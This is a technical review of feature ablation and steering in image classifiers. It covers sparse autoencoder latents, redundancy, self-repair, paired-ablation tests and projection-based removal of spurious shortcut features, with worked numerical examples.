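Steering subtracts the full wheel feature even when the picture has no wheel. The effect of rescaling the weights depends on what is in the picture, so Flovik can calculate a threshold for each image. Of the three methods, only setting the latent to zero leaves a wheel-free picture of a cat unchanged.

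### A latent for babies, boys and girls

Imagenette's classes are so few and so different that most can have a strong feature of their own. Flovik also trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to about 80% accuracy. An autoencoder with the same settings as before had more latents that responded to several classes. Latent 4 was strongly active on babies, boys and girls, while latent 19 was active mainly on aquarium fish.

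When Flovik suppressed the fish latent, accuracy on fish fell. The other classes changed little at moderate values of α but more at higher ones. Steering with the same latent gave nearly identical results. Flovik concludes that the autoencoder is the weak point, since it separates the classes less cleanly than on Imagenette, and that a better one would make the edits more precise.

That may be right for the fish. It seems less likely to help with latent 4, because babies, boys and girls really do look alike, just as trucks and buses both have wheels. Flovik reports only the edit to the fish latent, but suppressing latent 4 would have been more interesting. The scores for all three classes should fall, and the model might then classify the photographs as "man" or "woman", the other two classes of people in CIFAR-100.

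### The same edit in a vision transformer

Flovik repeated the Imagenette experiments on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, using the single vector that the model passes to its decision layer. The autoencoder again found a dominant latent for each class, and suppressing the church latent again reduced accuracy on churches to near zero with little effect on the other classes.

The classes differed more in how much suppression they could withstand. Flovik writes in one passage that every class could be brought close to zero accuracy, but in another discusses curves that level off above zero. Flovik suggests that other latents may still support a class after the edit has weakened its dominant one. Flovik proposes the same kind of redundancy for churches, but in neither case did anyone remove the other latents to check.

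The linear estimate of α_crit failed for most images in the transformer because the critical strength was high enough to switch many units off completely, as in the example with values 1.76 and 10. The exact values were also much further from α_50% than in the ResNet-18. Flovik attributes this to a curved representation space and less confident class scores. With less confident scores, the correct class would start with a smaller margin, so another class could score higher long before the correct class's score reached zero.

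The transformer experiments used only dominant latents, so they don't show whether a shared feature such as the tower would affect its classes as unevenly in a transformer.

### Ten autoencoders

An autoencoder's latents can depend on its random starting weights, so Flovik trained ten autoencoders on the same ResNet-18. The autoencoders learned different sets of latents, but suppressing the dominant church latent in each one gave almost the same accuracy curve, and the same classes were least affected.

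Flovik presents this as consistent with Paulo and Belrose's work, although they stress how much latents differ between starts and warn against treating them as a complete list of what a model uses. Their results offer Flovik some support, since this autoencoder uses a sparsity penalty, which is more stable than the TopK rule.

A better explanation for the matching curves is that a class's dominant latent is probably one of the recurring, informative latents that Gerasimov and colleagues identified. They experimented mainly on language models, but a class's dominant direction in a ten-class network should be especially easy to find again.

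The tower latent is weaker, and its effect on chain saws is small. Another autoencoder might instead have, for example, a steeple latent and a pump-column latent, and suppressing either one could affect a different set of classes. The ten-autoencoder experiment covers dominant latents, so this remains untested.

### Different networks and different batch sizes

Changing the network mattered much more than changing the autoencoder. Flovik trained several ResNet-18s on Imagenette with different random starts and training settings, and the hardest classes to suppress varied between them. Resistance to suppression therefore depends on the particular trained network rather than on the class itself. The tower result comes from one network, and in another, petrol pumps might resist suppression instead of churches.

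The setting that mattered most was the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update of its weights. With batches of 8 to 16, a moderate α brought every class to near-zero accuracy, and the curves for the ten classes looked alike. With batches of 64 to 128, many classes needed a much larger α, and Flovik could suppress only some of them completely. (The network with the tower feature used batches of 16.)

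In some networks, accuracy on a class fell and then partly recovered as α increased. Flovik compares this to effects that others have seen in adversarial attacks. The three-unit example shows a simpler way this can happen, in which suppression first weakens the correct class and then weakens the competing class even more.

Flovik attributes the batch-size effect to "sharp minima", settings of the weights where small changes quickly make the loss worse. Training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima, and Flovik argues that networks there have more entangled features, which are harder to suppress one at a time.

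*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) provides independent support for the first step. Networks trained on larger batches of handwritten digits ended in sharper minima and were less accurate on new images. This doesn't show that their features were more entangled, and Flovik didn't measure sharpness or entanglement.

The closest evidence on the second step comes from language models and is mild evidence against it. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that batch size hardly changed the overall geometry of the models' last-layer activations, such as how many dimensions they effectively use. It had a larger effect on the weights that turn those activations into scores. If image classifiers are similar, larger batches might affect suppression through the decision layer but leave the features mostly unchanged. However, two networks can use the same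 number of dimensions and still mix their features to different degrees.

A simpler explanation is that the large-batch networks were trained less. If Flovik used ten epochs throughout, a network with batches of 128 got only an eighth as many updates as one with batches of 16. It could then have stayed closer to the ImageNet network it started from, which had to distinguish 1,000 classes and probably had several useful features for each of these ten. Suppressing one feature would then leave more evidence for the class. Training the large-batch networks for as many updates as the small-batch ones would test this.

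The autoencoder could also be part of the cause. Flovik found that too weak a sparsity penalty spreads a class over several latents, that too strong a penalty leaves some classes without their own latent, and that the best setting depends on the network. A penalty that suits a network trained with small batches may therefore be wrong for one trained with large batches. If it is too weak, suppressing the top latent would remove only part of the class's evidence, and the class would look robust because the autoencoder had split its main feature.

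## Why some classes keep their accuracy when a feature is removed

Some classes keep their accuracy because they never used the feature. A fish detector, for example, has little to do with recognising trucks. Unchanged accuracy is harder to explain when the class's score does depend on the feature, as may have been the case when Flovik suppressed the tower feature and accuracy on churches hardly changed. The three main explanations are that other evidence may leave the class with enough margin, other features may carry the same information, or later layers may make up for the loss.

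### Margin, duplication and self-repair

In the invented classifier with the tower feature, the classifier still chooses "church" after the removal because stained glass gives that class 4 points. Nothing replaces the 3 points from the tower, but the remaining 4 are enough for the highest score. For a church with plain windows, the same removal lowers the score from 3 to 0, and the classifier chooses another class that scores 2 without using the tower.

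Now suppose the network has two features that respond to towers, each worth 3 points. The church with plain windows starts at 6, and removing one of the features leaves 3, still ahead of the competing class's 2. This duplication protects every photograph that shows a tower, whatever the windows look like. Both this case and the previous one count as redundancy, but only here do two features carry the same information.

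Self-repair needs a later layer that responds to the removal. Suppose again that there is one tower feature, in an early layer, and that a later unit computes ReLU(arch − tower) and adds 2.5 points to "church" for each unit of activation. If the photograph activates both the arch and tower features at strength 1, the later unit's activation is 0. Removing the tower feature directly lowers the "church" score by 3 points, but the later unit's activation rises to 1 and adds 2.5. The score falls only from 3 to 2.5, and "church" stays ahead.

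An edit to the final weights can't trigger self-repair, because the network has already computed every activation before it applies those weights. Changing one weight therefore changes only one term of a class's score. Self-repair can't explain why the churches kept their accuracy, or why some classes resisted suppression in Flovik's large-batch networks. Margin and duplication both remain possible explanations.

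### Twenty units for a ski resort

How much spare evidence a class has depends partly on how many units carry that evidence. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured this in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, one at a time and without retraining, and ranked the units by how much each removal reduced accuracy on a chosen class. For "ski resort", the top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

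They then removed whole groups of units. The figures for ski resorts come from a two-way test with equal weight on ski resorts and on all other scenes, so guessing gives 50%:

| Units removed | Ski resort | All 365 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network's accuracy on ski resorts is 31.4 points above chance. Removing 4 units eliminates more than half of that margin, and removing 20 eliminates nearly nine tenths. When only those 20 units, 4% of the layer, are left in place, the network keeps nearly nine tenths of the margin. This pattern is typical of the 365 classes. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6%.

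The evidence for a class is therefore concentrated in a group of units, and the rest of the layer doesn't hold a second copy that the later layers can use. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training photographs and tested their removal on other photographs, so the result doesn't come from picking units that happened to matter for the test set.

The 20 units also matter to classes other than ski resorts. Removing them lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, but over 365 classes that adds up to about 256 points of class accuracy. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those points, so the other classes together lost at least 150. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a recognisable concept tend to be important to many classes.

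Vision transformers may concentrate their evidence too. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that accuracy held up when a large share of the neurons were zeroed at random, as long as a few key neurons in each layer were kept. Keeping more than about five lowered accuracy. If the ranking of neurons were reliable, keeping more should have helped or at least done no harm.

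### Which classes lose the most

Classes differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when units are removed. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained the same small convolutional network on three sets of images: handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters and clothing. They removed a random half of the units in one layer, repeated this 100 times and averaged the loss for each class.

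Among the digits, 7 lost the most accuracy and 3 the least. Among the Japanese characters, damage to the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points for one class and only 0.4 for another. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the network uses more of its capacity for 7 than for 3, or that it represents 3 more redundantly, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

If the margin explanation is right, classes that the network already misclassifies more often should have smaller margins and lose more accuracy when a feature is removed. The correlation between a class's original error and its drop in accuracy was positive in all three networks (0.60, 0.48 and 0.26), but with ten classes in each, none was statistically significant. Margin may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since 3 and 7 were about equally well separated from the other digits in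 the original images.

A class can also look robust only because the damaged network predicts it too often. For example, a network that calls almost everything a 3 will still get nearly every real 3 right. Counting the other images that the network wrongly labels as 3s reveals the problem. The two-way test that Bau and colleagues used guards against it, because images of other scenes count for half of the score.

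### Suppressing one latent in an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that removing features from an aircraft classifier changed almost nothing. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Deepshik Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the classifier's last feature layer and chose eight latents with a recognisable theme, such as landing gear, cockpits or the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma tested each latent on the 50 image patches that activated it most.

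Sharma compared suppressing the latent with blurring the part of the picture that activated it:

| Change | Average loss of margin | Predictions changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent suppressed at one position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Latent suppressed everywhere | 0.113 | 0% |
| Region blurred | 4.909 | 22.0% |
| Random region blurred | 1.106 | 4.5% |

The losses for latents are measured against the unedited reconstruction. Suppressing a random latent changed the margin by about 0.001. The selected latents contribute to the class scores, but very little.

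No prediction changed because the predicted class in each photograph had a large enough lead over the next class. Even a loss of 4.9 points changed fewer than a quarter of the predictions, so most of these photographs must have had leads far larger than 0.113. Images with the strongest landing gear or cockpit signal are probably also among the easiest to classify. Self-repair is an unlikely explanation, because only an averaging step and the classifier's final layers come after the edit.

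But a large margin doesn't explain why each latent contributed so little. The clearest case is the latent for flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring its region changed 54% of the predictions, the most of any of the eight latents. Yet suppressing the latent everywhere left the average margin unchanged and lowered the correct class's score by only 0.012. The latent is active where the evidence is, but the classifier must get nearly all of that evidence through other latents.

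Those other latents could also represent the fairings, or they could represent the wing, the engine and the rest of the blurred region. Sharma suppressed latents only one at a time and suggests removing groups of related latents next. The eight latents are also a small, hand-picked sample from a single autoencoder.

### Removing two features together

Removing features in pairs can show whether one makes up for another. The test measures the drop from removing A, the drop from removing B and the drop from removing both:

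excess = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

Suppose removing feature A lowers a class's accuracy by 1 point, removing feature B lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 40. The combined drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 40 − 1 − 2 = 37 points. Each feature looks unimportant when removed alone because the other is still there.

It is tempting to conclude that A and B carry the same information, but accuracy can show this excess even when the two features have nothing in common and their effects on the scores add exactly. Take 100 photographs that the classifier gets right. On every one, A contributes 2.0 points to the margin and B contributes 2.5. One photograph has a margin of 1.5, another has 2.2, 38 have 4.0, and the remaining 60 have more than 6:

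| Removed | Loss of margin | Photographs now wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 1 |
| B | 2.5 | 2 |
| A and B | 4.5 | 40 |

Removing both features reduces the margin by exactly the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, so the excess in margin is zero. Accuracy falls only when a rival class overtakes the correct one. The excess in accuracy is still 37 points, because 38 photographs are classified correctly when either feature is removed alone but misclassified when both are removed.

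The test therefore has to record scores as well as accuracy. At the penultimate layer, the excess in any class score is always zero because each feature contributes a separate term to the sum. The excess is also zero for the gap between the correct class and one fixed rival. It may not be zero for the margin, because the runner-up can change. For example, removing the wheel feature made "cat" the closest rival of "automobile". An excess in accuracy at this layer can't reveal duplicated information, so finding duplicates there requires comparing when the features are active.

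Probabilities are a poor substitute for scores because they barely change when a large lead shrinks. With two classes, the correct class has a probability of 99.995% when its score leads by 10 points and 99.9% when it leads by 7.

In earlier layers, scores can show a real excess. In the self-repair example, removing the tower lowers the score by 0.5 points, removing the arch doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by all 3 points, an excess of 2.5 over the sum of the separate drops. Two tower features that feed a unit with a maximum output would also give a positive excess, because either one is enough to keep the unit at its maximum. The test therefore detects compensation but doesn't distinguish duplication from self-repair.

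### Reading a negative excess

A negative excess means that removing both features lowers accuracy by less than the sum of the two separate drops. This happens when B works only on the output of A, so neither feature can replace the other. If removing either one lowers accuracy by 40 points and removing both also lowers it by 40, the excess is −40.

Some researchers nevertheless call this pattern redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Removing two related SAE features together had 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. The paper concludes that each feature carries a copy of the same information.

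If the ratios compare the sizes of changes that can point in different directions, unrelated features would give ratios similar to these. Two equal changes at right angles have a combined length 0.71 times the sum of their separate lengths, and for three changes all at right angles to each other, the ratio is 0.58. A backup feature that matters only once the main feature is removed would instead push the ratio above 1.

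### Finding a backup that is normally inactive

Testing every pair quickly becomes expensive. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and some backups appear only after several features are gone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, propose a cheaper method for language models. They remove a known set of important components S, then measure how much the effect of every other component u has grown:

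growth(u) = effect of removing u after S is gone − effect of removing u with S present

The main example is GPT-2 small, an early language model, completing a sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Three attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between words, supply the name "Mary". Removing all three reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" from 2.57 to only 2.29, because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as their individual effects combined.

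Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single components in the intact model can give identical results for a completely inactive backup and a component that never matters. Their growth score ranked a true backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the score no longer found these backups. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

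The same procedure would work in an image classifier. An experimenter could remove the tower feature from an early layer and measure which other features became more important for churches. If the feature were removed from the penultimate layer instead, each remaining feature's effect on the scores would stay the same, so only its effect on accuracy could grow.

### Redundancy spread over a whole layer

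A layer can duplicate information without having identifiable pairs of duplicate units. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained new linear classifiers on random selections of penultimate units. With 20% of the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the new classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of that of a classifier trained on the full layer. Different random selections worked about equally well, so the information is spread throughout the layer.

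How many units are dispensable depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues measured the share they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

| Network | Units | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the other two datasets have about a hundred, so finer distinctions seem to need more units. The width of the penultimate layer also matters. When Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only eight units in that layer, the new classifiers needed more than 90% of them.

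One explanation for the result comes from comparing random units with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. A classifier trained on k random units did about as well as one trained on the top k components once k exceeded about 20% of the layer's units. A random selection of that size therefore captures most of the variation that any k dimensions could.

This is consistent with the ski resort result, where removing 20 of 512 units was enough to ruin a class. Bau and colleagues removed the units that mattered most, whereas a random 20 would include, on average, fewer than one of the top 20. They also left the remaining weights alone, while Nanda and colleagues trained new ones. Information about snow could survive in the other 492 units even if the original network couldn't use it.

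The averages also hide large losses in individual classes. As Nanda and colleagues discarded units, accuracy fell mainly in a few classes, and the predictions became less varied. If ten classes each start at 90% accuracy, one could fall to zero and the average would still be 81%, which is 90% of the original and so meets the 90% criterion. A layer can therefore be highly redundant overall and still have little redundancy for a particular class.

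### When random parts of a layer act as copies

Some networks tolerate the loss of random units without retraining. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) reports that in wide networks, any sufficiently large random group of units in the last hidden layer behaves almost like a copy of the whole layer. These groups, which the paper calls clones, differ only by small, unrelated errors. They appear only if the network is wide enough and has been trained until it classifies almost all the training images correctly.

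*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes a test in which the experimenter keeps a random group of w units, sets all the others to zero and leaves the weights unchanged. Above a certain group size, the test error falls in proportion to 1/√w. Averaging w independent measurements reduces their random error at the same rate, so the result suggests that the units carry many noisy copies of the same information.

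Redundant units, or clones, protect a class against the loss of individual units, but not necessarily against the loss of a feature. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the activations of a 512-unit layer varied in only about 12 dimensions. If every clone carries the wheel signal, removing one unit barely weakens it, but subtracting the wheel direction from the whole layer removes the signal from all the clones. Redundancy among units is therefore a weak explanation for why a class keeps its accuracy when a direction is removed.

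A layer may also contain directions that hardly matter to any class. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) identifies such directions in CLIP and similar models. Removing them didn't affect top-five accuracy on ImageNet, while removing the same number of random directions usually lowered it, severely in one large CLIP model. So a class may keep its accuracy because the removed direction carried no useful information, even if no other feature could have replaced it.

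Retraining can also restore accuracy, unlike self-repair, by changing the network's weights; self-repair happens within a single pass with the weights fixed. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 recovered from most removals after further training. But when the experimenters removed the neurons with the largest weights, accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of guessing, even after 20 epochs. The removal may have left the network in a state from which ordinary training couldn't recover. Missing information is an unlikely reason, since a smaller network trained from scratch does much better.

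### Evidence that later layers respond

Researchers first studied self-repair mainly in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one layer often made later attention layers contribute more to the correct answer. Some later layers that normally lowered that answer's score also lowered it less. The removals still did damage, but much less than they would have without these changes. The effect disappeared for removals in very late layers, because few layers remained to compensate.

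One way to detect self-repair is to read out a prediction immediately after the removed layer and compare it with the final one. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. In some cases the immediate prediction became much worse while the final one hardly changed, so the later layers must have restored it. In TabPFN 2.5, one of these models, the damage from removing an early layer usually persisted to the final prediction.

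A more direct test holds the later layers at their original outputs. In the church example, fixing the later unit at 0 would make removing the tower lower the score by 3 points instead of 0.5, so the repair is worth 2.5 points. When Gong and colleagues did this with the backup heads they had found, the correct name's lead fell sharply. Gandelsman and colleagues used the same logic to show that CLIP lost less accuracy when its later layers could recompute their activations.

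### Size-matched controls in MambaVision

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) looked for compensation in an image classifier. MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the image patches in sequence. They replaced a block's output with its average over 256 images and measured accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

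The experiment also included a control that changes the activations at the same place and by the same amount as replacing the block's output, but shuffles the change among the channels so that it is unrelated to what the block computed. If replacing the output does no more damage than the shuffled change, the damage doesn't show what the block contributes.

In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 points, and the controls lowered it by nearly the same amount. The most harmful removal lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while its control lowered it by 1.29. Ranking these blocks by damage would therefore mostly show where the network is sensitive to any disturbance. Comparing removals with controls can reveal a difference where there is one, since in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, some removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than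 their controls did.

Removing whole groups gave a different result:

| Removed together | Accuracy lost | Multiple of the single drops combined | Same multiple for the controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 Mamba blocks | 3.9 points | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 attention blocks | 20.6 points | 7.0 | 2.5 |

These controls apply the same shuffle to every block in a stage, so changes that pushed in the same direction before shuffling still do so afterward. The shuffled changes are meaningless, but they still did more damage together than separately, as expected if each one first uses up part of the margin. The real removals did far more damage together than the shuffled changes did, so the blocks compensate for each other in a way that depends on what they compute.

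The results for pairs are weaker. The strongest pair is two neighbouring attention blocks. Removing them separately lowered accuracy by 1.13 and 0.58 points, while removing both lowered it by about 3.9, an excess of 2.16 points over the sum. The shuffled controls produced an excess of 1.32 points. For the next three pairs, the excess was hardly larger than in the controls. Without the controls, all four pairs would have looked like good evidence of backup.

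Kousar and Zia compare this compensation to self-repair in language models. Their group removals fit that interpretation, but duplicated information would produce the same pattern. Holding the later blocks at their original outputs would help separate the two explanations. The accuracies are averages over 1,000 classes, so they don't show whether a class that keeps its accuracy when one block is removed does so because of the other blocks.

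### The type of ablation affects the apparent repair

The amount of repair that an experiment seems to reveal can depend on whether the experimenter sets a feature to zero or replaces it with its average. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue this from experiments on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a similar false one and placed every intervention on a common scale, called the dose:

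λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the experimenter gives the feature, m is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the original one. Suppose a feature activates at 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so m = 4 and Δ = −2 when the true statement is the original. Leaving the feature at 5 gives a dose of 1. Replacing it with an average of 4 gives 0, which removes the difference between true and false. Swapping in 3, its activation on the false statement, gives −1. Setting it to zero gives −4, far beyond the value for the opposite answer.

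Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the correct answer at different doses. Between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the portion of the later part's contribution that doesn't depend on the altered feature, and γ is how strongly the later part responds to that feature. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the later part contributes −0.5 in the intact model, 0.5 after the average replaces the feature and 1.5 after the swap. The apparent repair is therefore 1 point with the average and 2 with the swap, although the network is the same.

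A negative γ means that the later component was already working against the feature. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight and argue that removing the feature releases this existing opposition and doesn't switch on anything new. Of 81 later components, 68 followed the line reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well.

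This differs from the account by Gong and colleagues, in which a backup is inactive until the main components fail. Weakening the feature gradually can distinguish the two mechanisms. A counterweight should respond in proportion from the start, while a backup should stay inactive until the feature falls below some threshold. The later unit in the church example can behave either way. With arch at 1, it rises as soon as the tower weakens, but with arch at 0.5, it stays at zero until the tower has lost half its strength.

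The language models performed only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the later components because their weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood. The proportion of counterweights may therefore be very different in other settings. An image classifier with 1,000 classes has no single opposite for each photograph, so the scale would have to use a particular rival class as the opposite, such as "petrol pump" for a church.

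In image classifiers, it matters what replaces the output that is removed. Kousar and Zia replaced the output of MambaVision blocks with either the block's average output or its output on another random image. Swapping in another image's output did significantly more damage than using the average in seven of the 12 blocks, and significantly less in none. They attribute this to swaps changing the activations about 1.4 times as much. A class may therefore keep its accuracy when the average is used but lose accuracy under a swap.

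## Removing an unwanted feature with less damage to other classes

People also remove features to repair a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe several cases. One network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner, another recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a third diagnosed pneumonia from markers that differed between hospitals. Test images often contain the same tags and markers as the training images, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the classifier elsewhere.

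Removing an unwanted feature can harm classes that use it legitimately. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing stripes would also make it harder for the network to tell zebras from horses. This would happen even if the removed direction encoded only stripes, just as a latent that encodes only wheels still affects every vehicle. But the direction that researchers remove often encodes other features too, and the damage from removing those is avoidable.

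### Fitting a direction and projecting it out

To find the direction for a timestamp, researchers collect images with and without one and record a layer's activations. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit the direction w by minimising

|Z − t wᵀ − b|²

Each row of Z holds the activations for one image, t is +1 for images with a timestamp and −1 for the others, and b is a constant. With these labels, the solution is half the difference between the two groups' average activations, so the direction also reflects anything else that differs between the groups.

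Erogullari and colleagues created such a case with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a network to recognise blond hair and added a timestamp to 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the timestamped images and 10% of the rest. If the two classes were the same size, 99% of the timestamped images would show blond hair, compared with 38% of the rest. The fitted direction would then contain the timestamp with a weight of 1, blond hair with 0.61 and the box with 0.40. Even if the network stored the three features as perpendicular directions of equal length, the "timestamp" direction would have a cosine of 0.49 with blond hair.

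Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC, then removes the direction while the classifier runs:

a′ = a − (v · (a − z̄)) v

Here a is the image's activation vector, v is the fitted direction scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average activation of images without the unwanted feature. The edit gives every image the same value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

### How much another concept loses

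Suppose blond hair has the direction u, also of length 1, and its cosine with v is ρ. Blond hair at strength s then has a component of ρs along v. The projection removes this component and leaves s(u − ρv), which has length s√(1 − ρ²). A readout along u falls from s to s(1 − ρ²), apart from a constant that is the same for every image. The readout loses 1% at a cosine of 0.1, 36% at 0.6, and 81% at 0.9. A negative cosine causes the same loss as a positive one of the same size.

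The effect on the prediction also depends on the class weights. Take an invented layer with the timestamp at (1, 0) and blond hair at (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine is 0.6. Let the lead of "blond" over "not blond" be 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. A positive lead means the classifier answers "blond":

| Photograph | Original lead | After projection, z̄ from images that are 10% blond | After projection, z̄ from images that are 50% blond |
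| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not blond, no timestamp | −1.00 | −0.88 | −0.40 |
| Not blond, timestamp | 1.00 | −0.88 | −0.40 |
| Blond, no timestamp | 1.00 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Blond, timestamp | 3.00 | −0.08 | 0.40 |

The original classifier mislabels the person who isn't blond but has a timestamp on the photograph. Projection corrects this error in both versions, but in the first it also causes the classifier to label both blond people "not blond". There, projection removes the timestamp signal along with the part of the hair signal that lies in the same direction, and both counted towards "blond". Removing a shortcut is therefore most likely to harm the class it favoured.

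The choice of images for z̄ also matters. If few of them show blond people, the projection gives everyone a value typical of non-blond people.

### When projection changes every answer

Bareeva and colleagues tested P-ClArC on computer-generated birds. They added a green box to a third of the class 0 training images and relabelled those images as class 1, so the networks learned to answer "class 1" whenever they saw the box. The table shows accuracy before and after projection:

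| Network | Clean, before | Clean, after | With box, before | With box, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 12.1% | 100.0% |
| VGG-16 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% | 91.6% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The perfect score for ResNet-18 is misleading because a network that called every bird class 0 would get the same figures. There are 100 test birds of each class. If 33 of the class 0 birds have a box, 167 birds are clean and 67 of those belong to class 0, so such a network would score 67/167, or 40.1%, on the clean birds. The VGG-16 figures match a network that calls every bird class 1.

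Images of class 1 birds without the box strongly activated the box direction in ResNet-18. Bareeva and colleagues had fitted this direction on pairs of images that differed only in the box, so an unbalanced choice of images can't be the only cause of the overlap. The network had learned in training to associate the box with class 1, and it seems to have represented the two similarly.

Removing more directions did more damage. In a ten-class version with ten unwanted background objects, projecting out the objects' directions lowered clean accuracy from 87–93% to 4–11%. In EfficientNet-B0, one object's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average features of one bird class.

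### Fitting directions that don't overlap

Erogullari and colleagues try to prevent this damage by fitting the directions for many concepts together and penalising overlap:

L = L_fit + α |CCᵀ − I|²

Each row of C is one concept's direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs when the directions have length 1. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 to the penalty, while a perpendicular pair adds nothing. A further weight increases the penalty for chosen pairs.

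Erogullari and colleagues tested this with VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA and on computer-generated birds whose beak and tail types often occurred together. After 300 epochs, the directions were almost perpendicular. To check that each direction still represented its concept, they used AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Average AUROC fell only slightly. Among the CelebA attributes on VGG-16, it fell most for "young" and rose for "pale skin". When α was too large, the directions became perpendicular but stopped matching their concepts.

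In the timestamp experiment, projecting out the ordinary direction improved accuracy only slightly on photographs with a timestamp and lowered it considerably on clean ones. Projecting out the perpendicular direction instead let the network do well on both. Neither projection changed the network's weights. The main drawback is that the method needs labels: it can protect blond hair only if someone has labelled which photographs show it.

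Removing a perpendicular direction can also leave some of the shortcut in place. In the invented layer, the direction perpendicular to blond hair is (0.8, −0.6). Projecting it out leaves the clean photographs unchanged, but turns the timestamp from (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which is the hair direction at strength 0.6. The non-blond person with a timestamp still gets a lead of 0.2 for "blond". If the network itself stores two features in overlapping directions, part of one has to stay in order to protect the other fully. The good results on timestamped photographs suggest that much of the overlap in this experiment came from the fitting.

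### One class, a smaller dose, or selected images

Another option is to change the feature's weight for one class only. In the invented classifier where "church" and "pump" both give the tower a weight of 3, setting only the pump weight to zero leaves the "church" score on church photographs unchanged. On the pump photograph, "pump" falls from 5 to 2, while "truck" and "church" both score 3. Removing the tower for every class also made "truck" win, but "church" fell to 0. Editing one class preserves the other classes' scores, even on photographs where those classes are wrong. Those classes also still depend on the feature as much as before.

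One compromise is to weaken the feature for every class, which Flovik's edit of the tower feature can also do. If the projection moves each image only a fraction λ of the way, a second concept keeps 1 − λρ² of its readout. In the blond example with 10% blond images in z̄, the model classifies the timestamped photograph of someone who isn't blond correctly once λ exceeds 0.53, and it classifies the clean photograph of a blond person correctly until λ reaches 0.93, so any value in between works for both.

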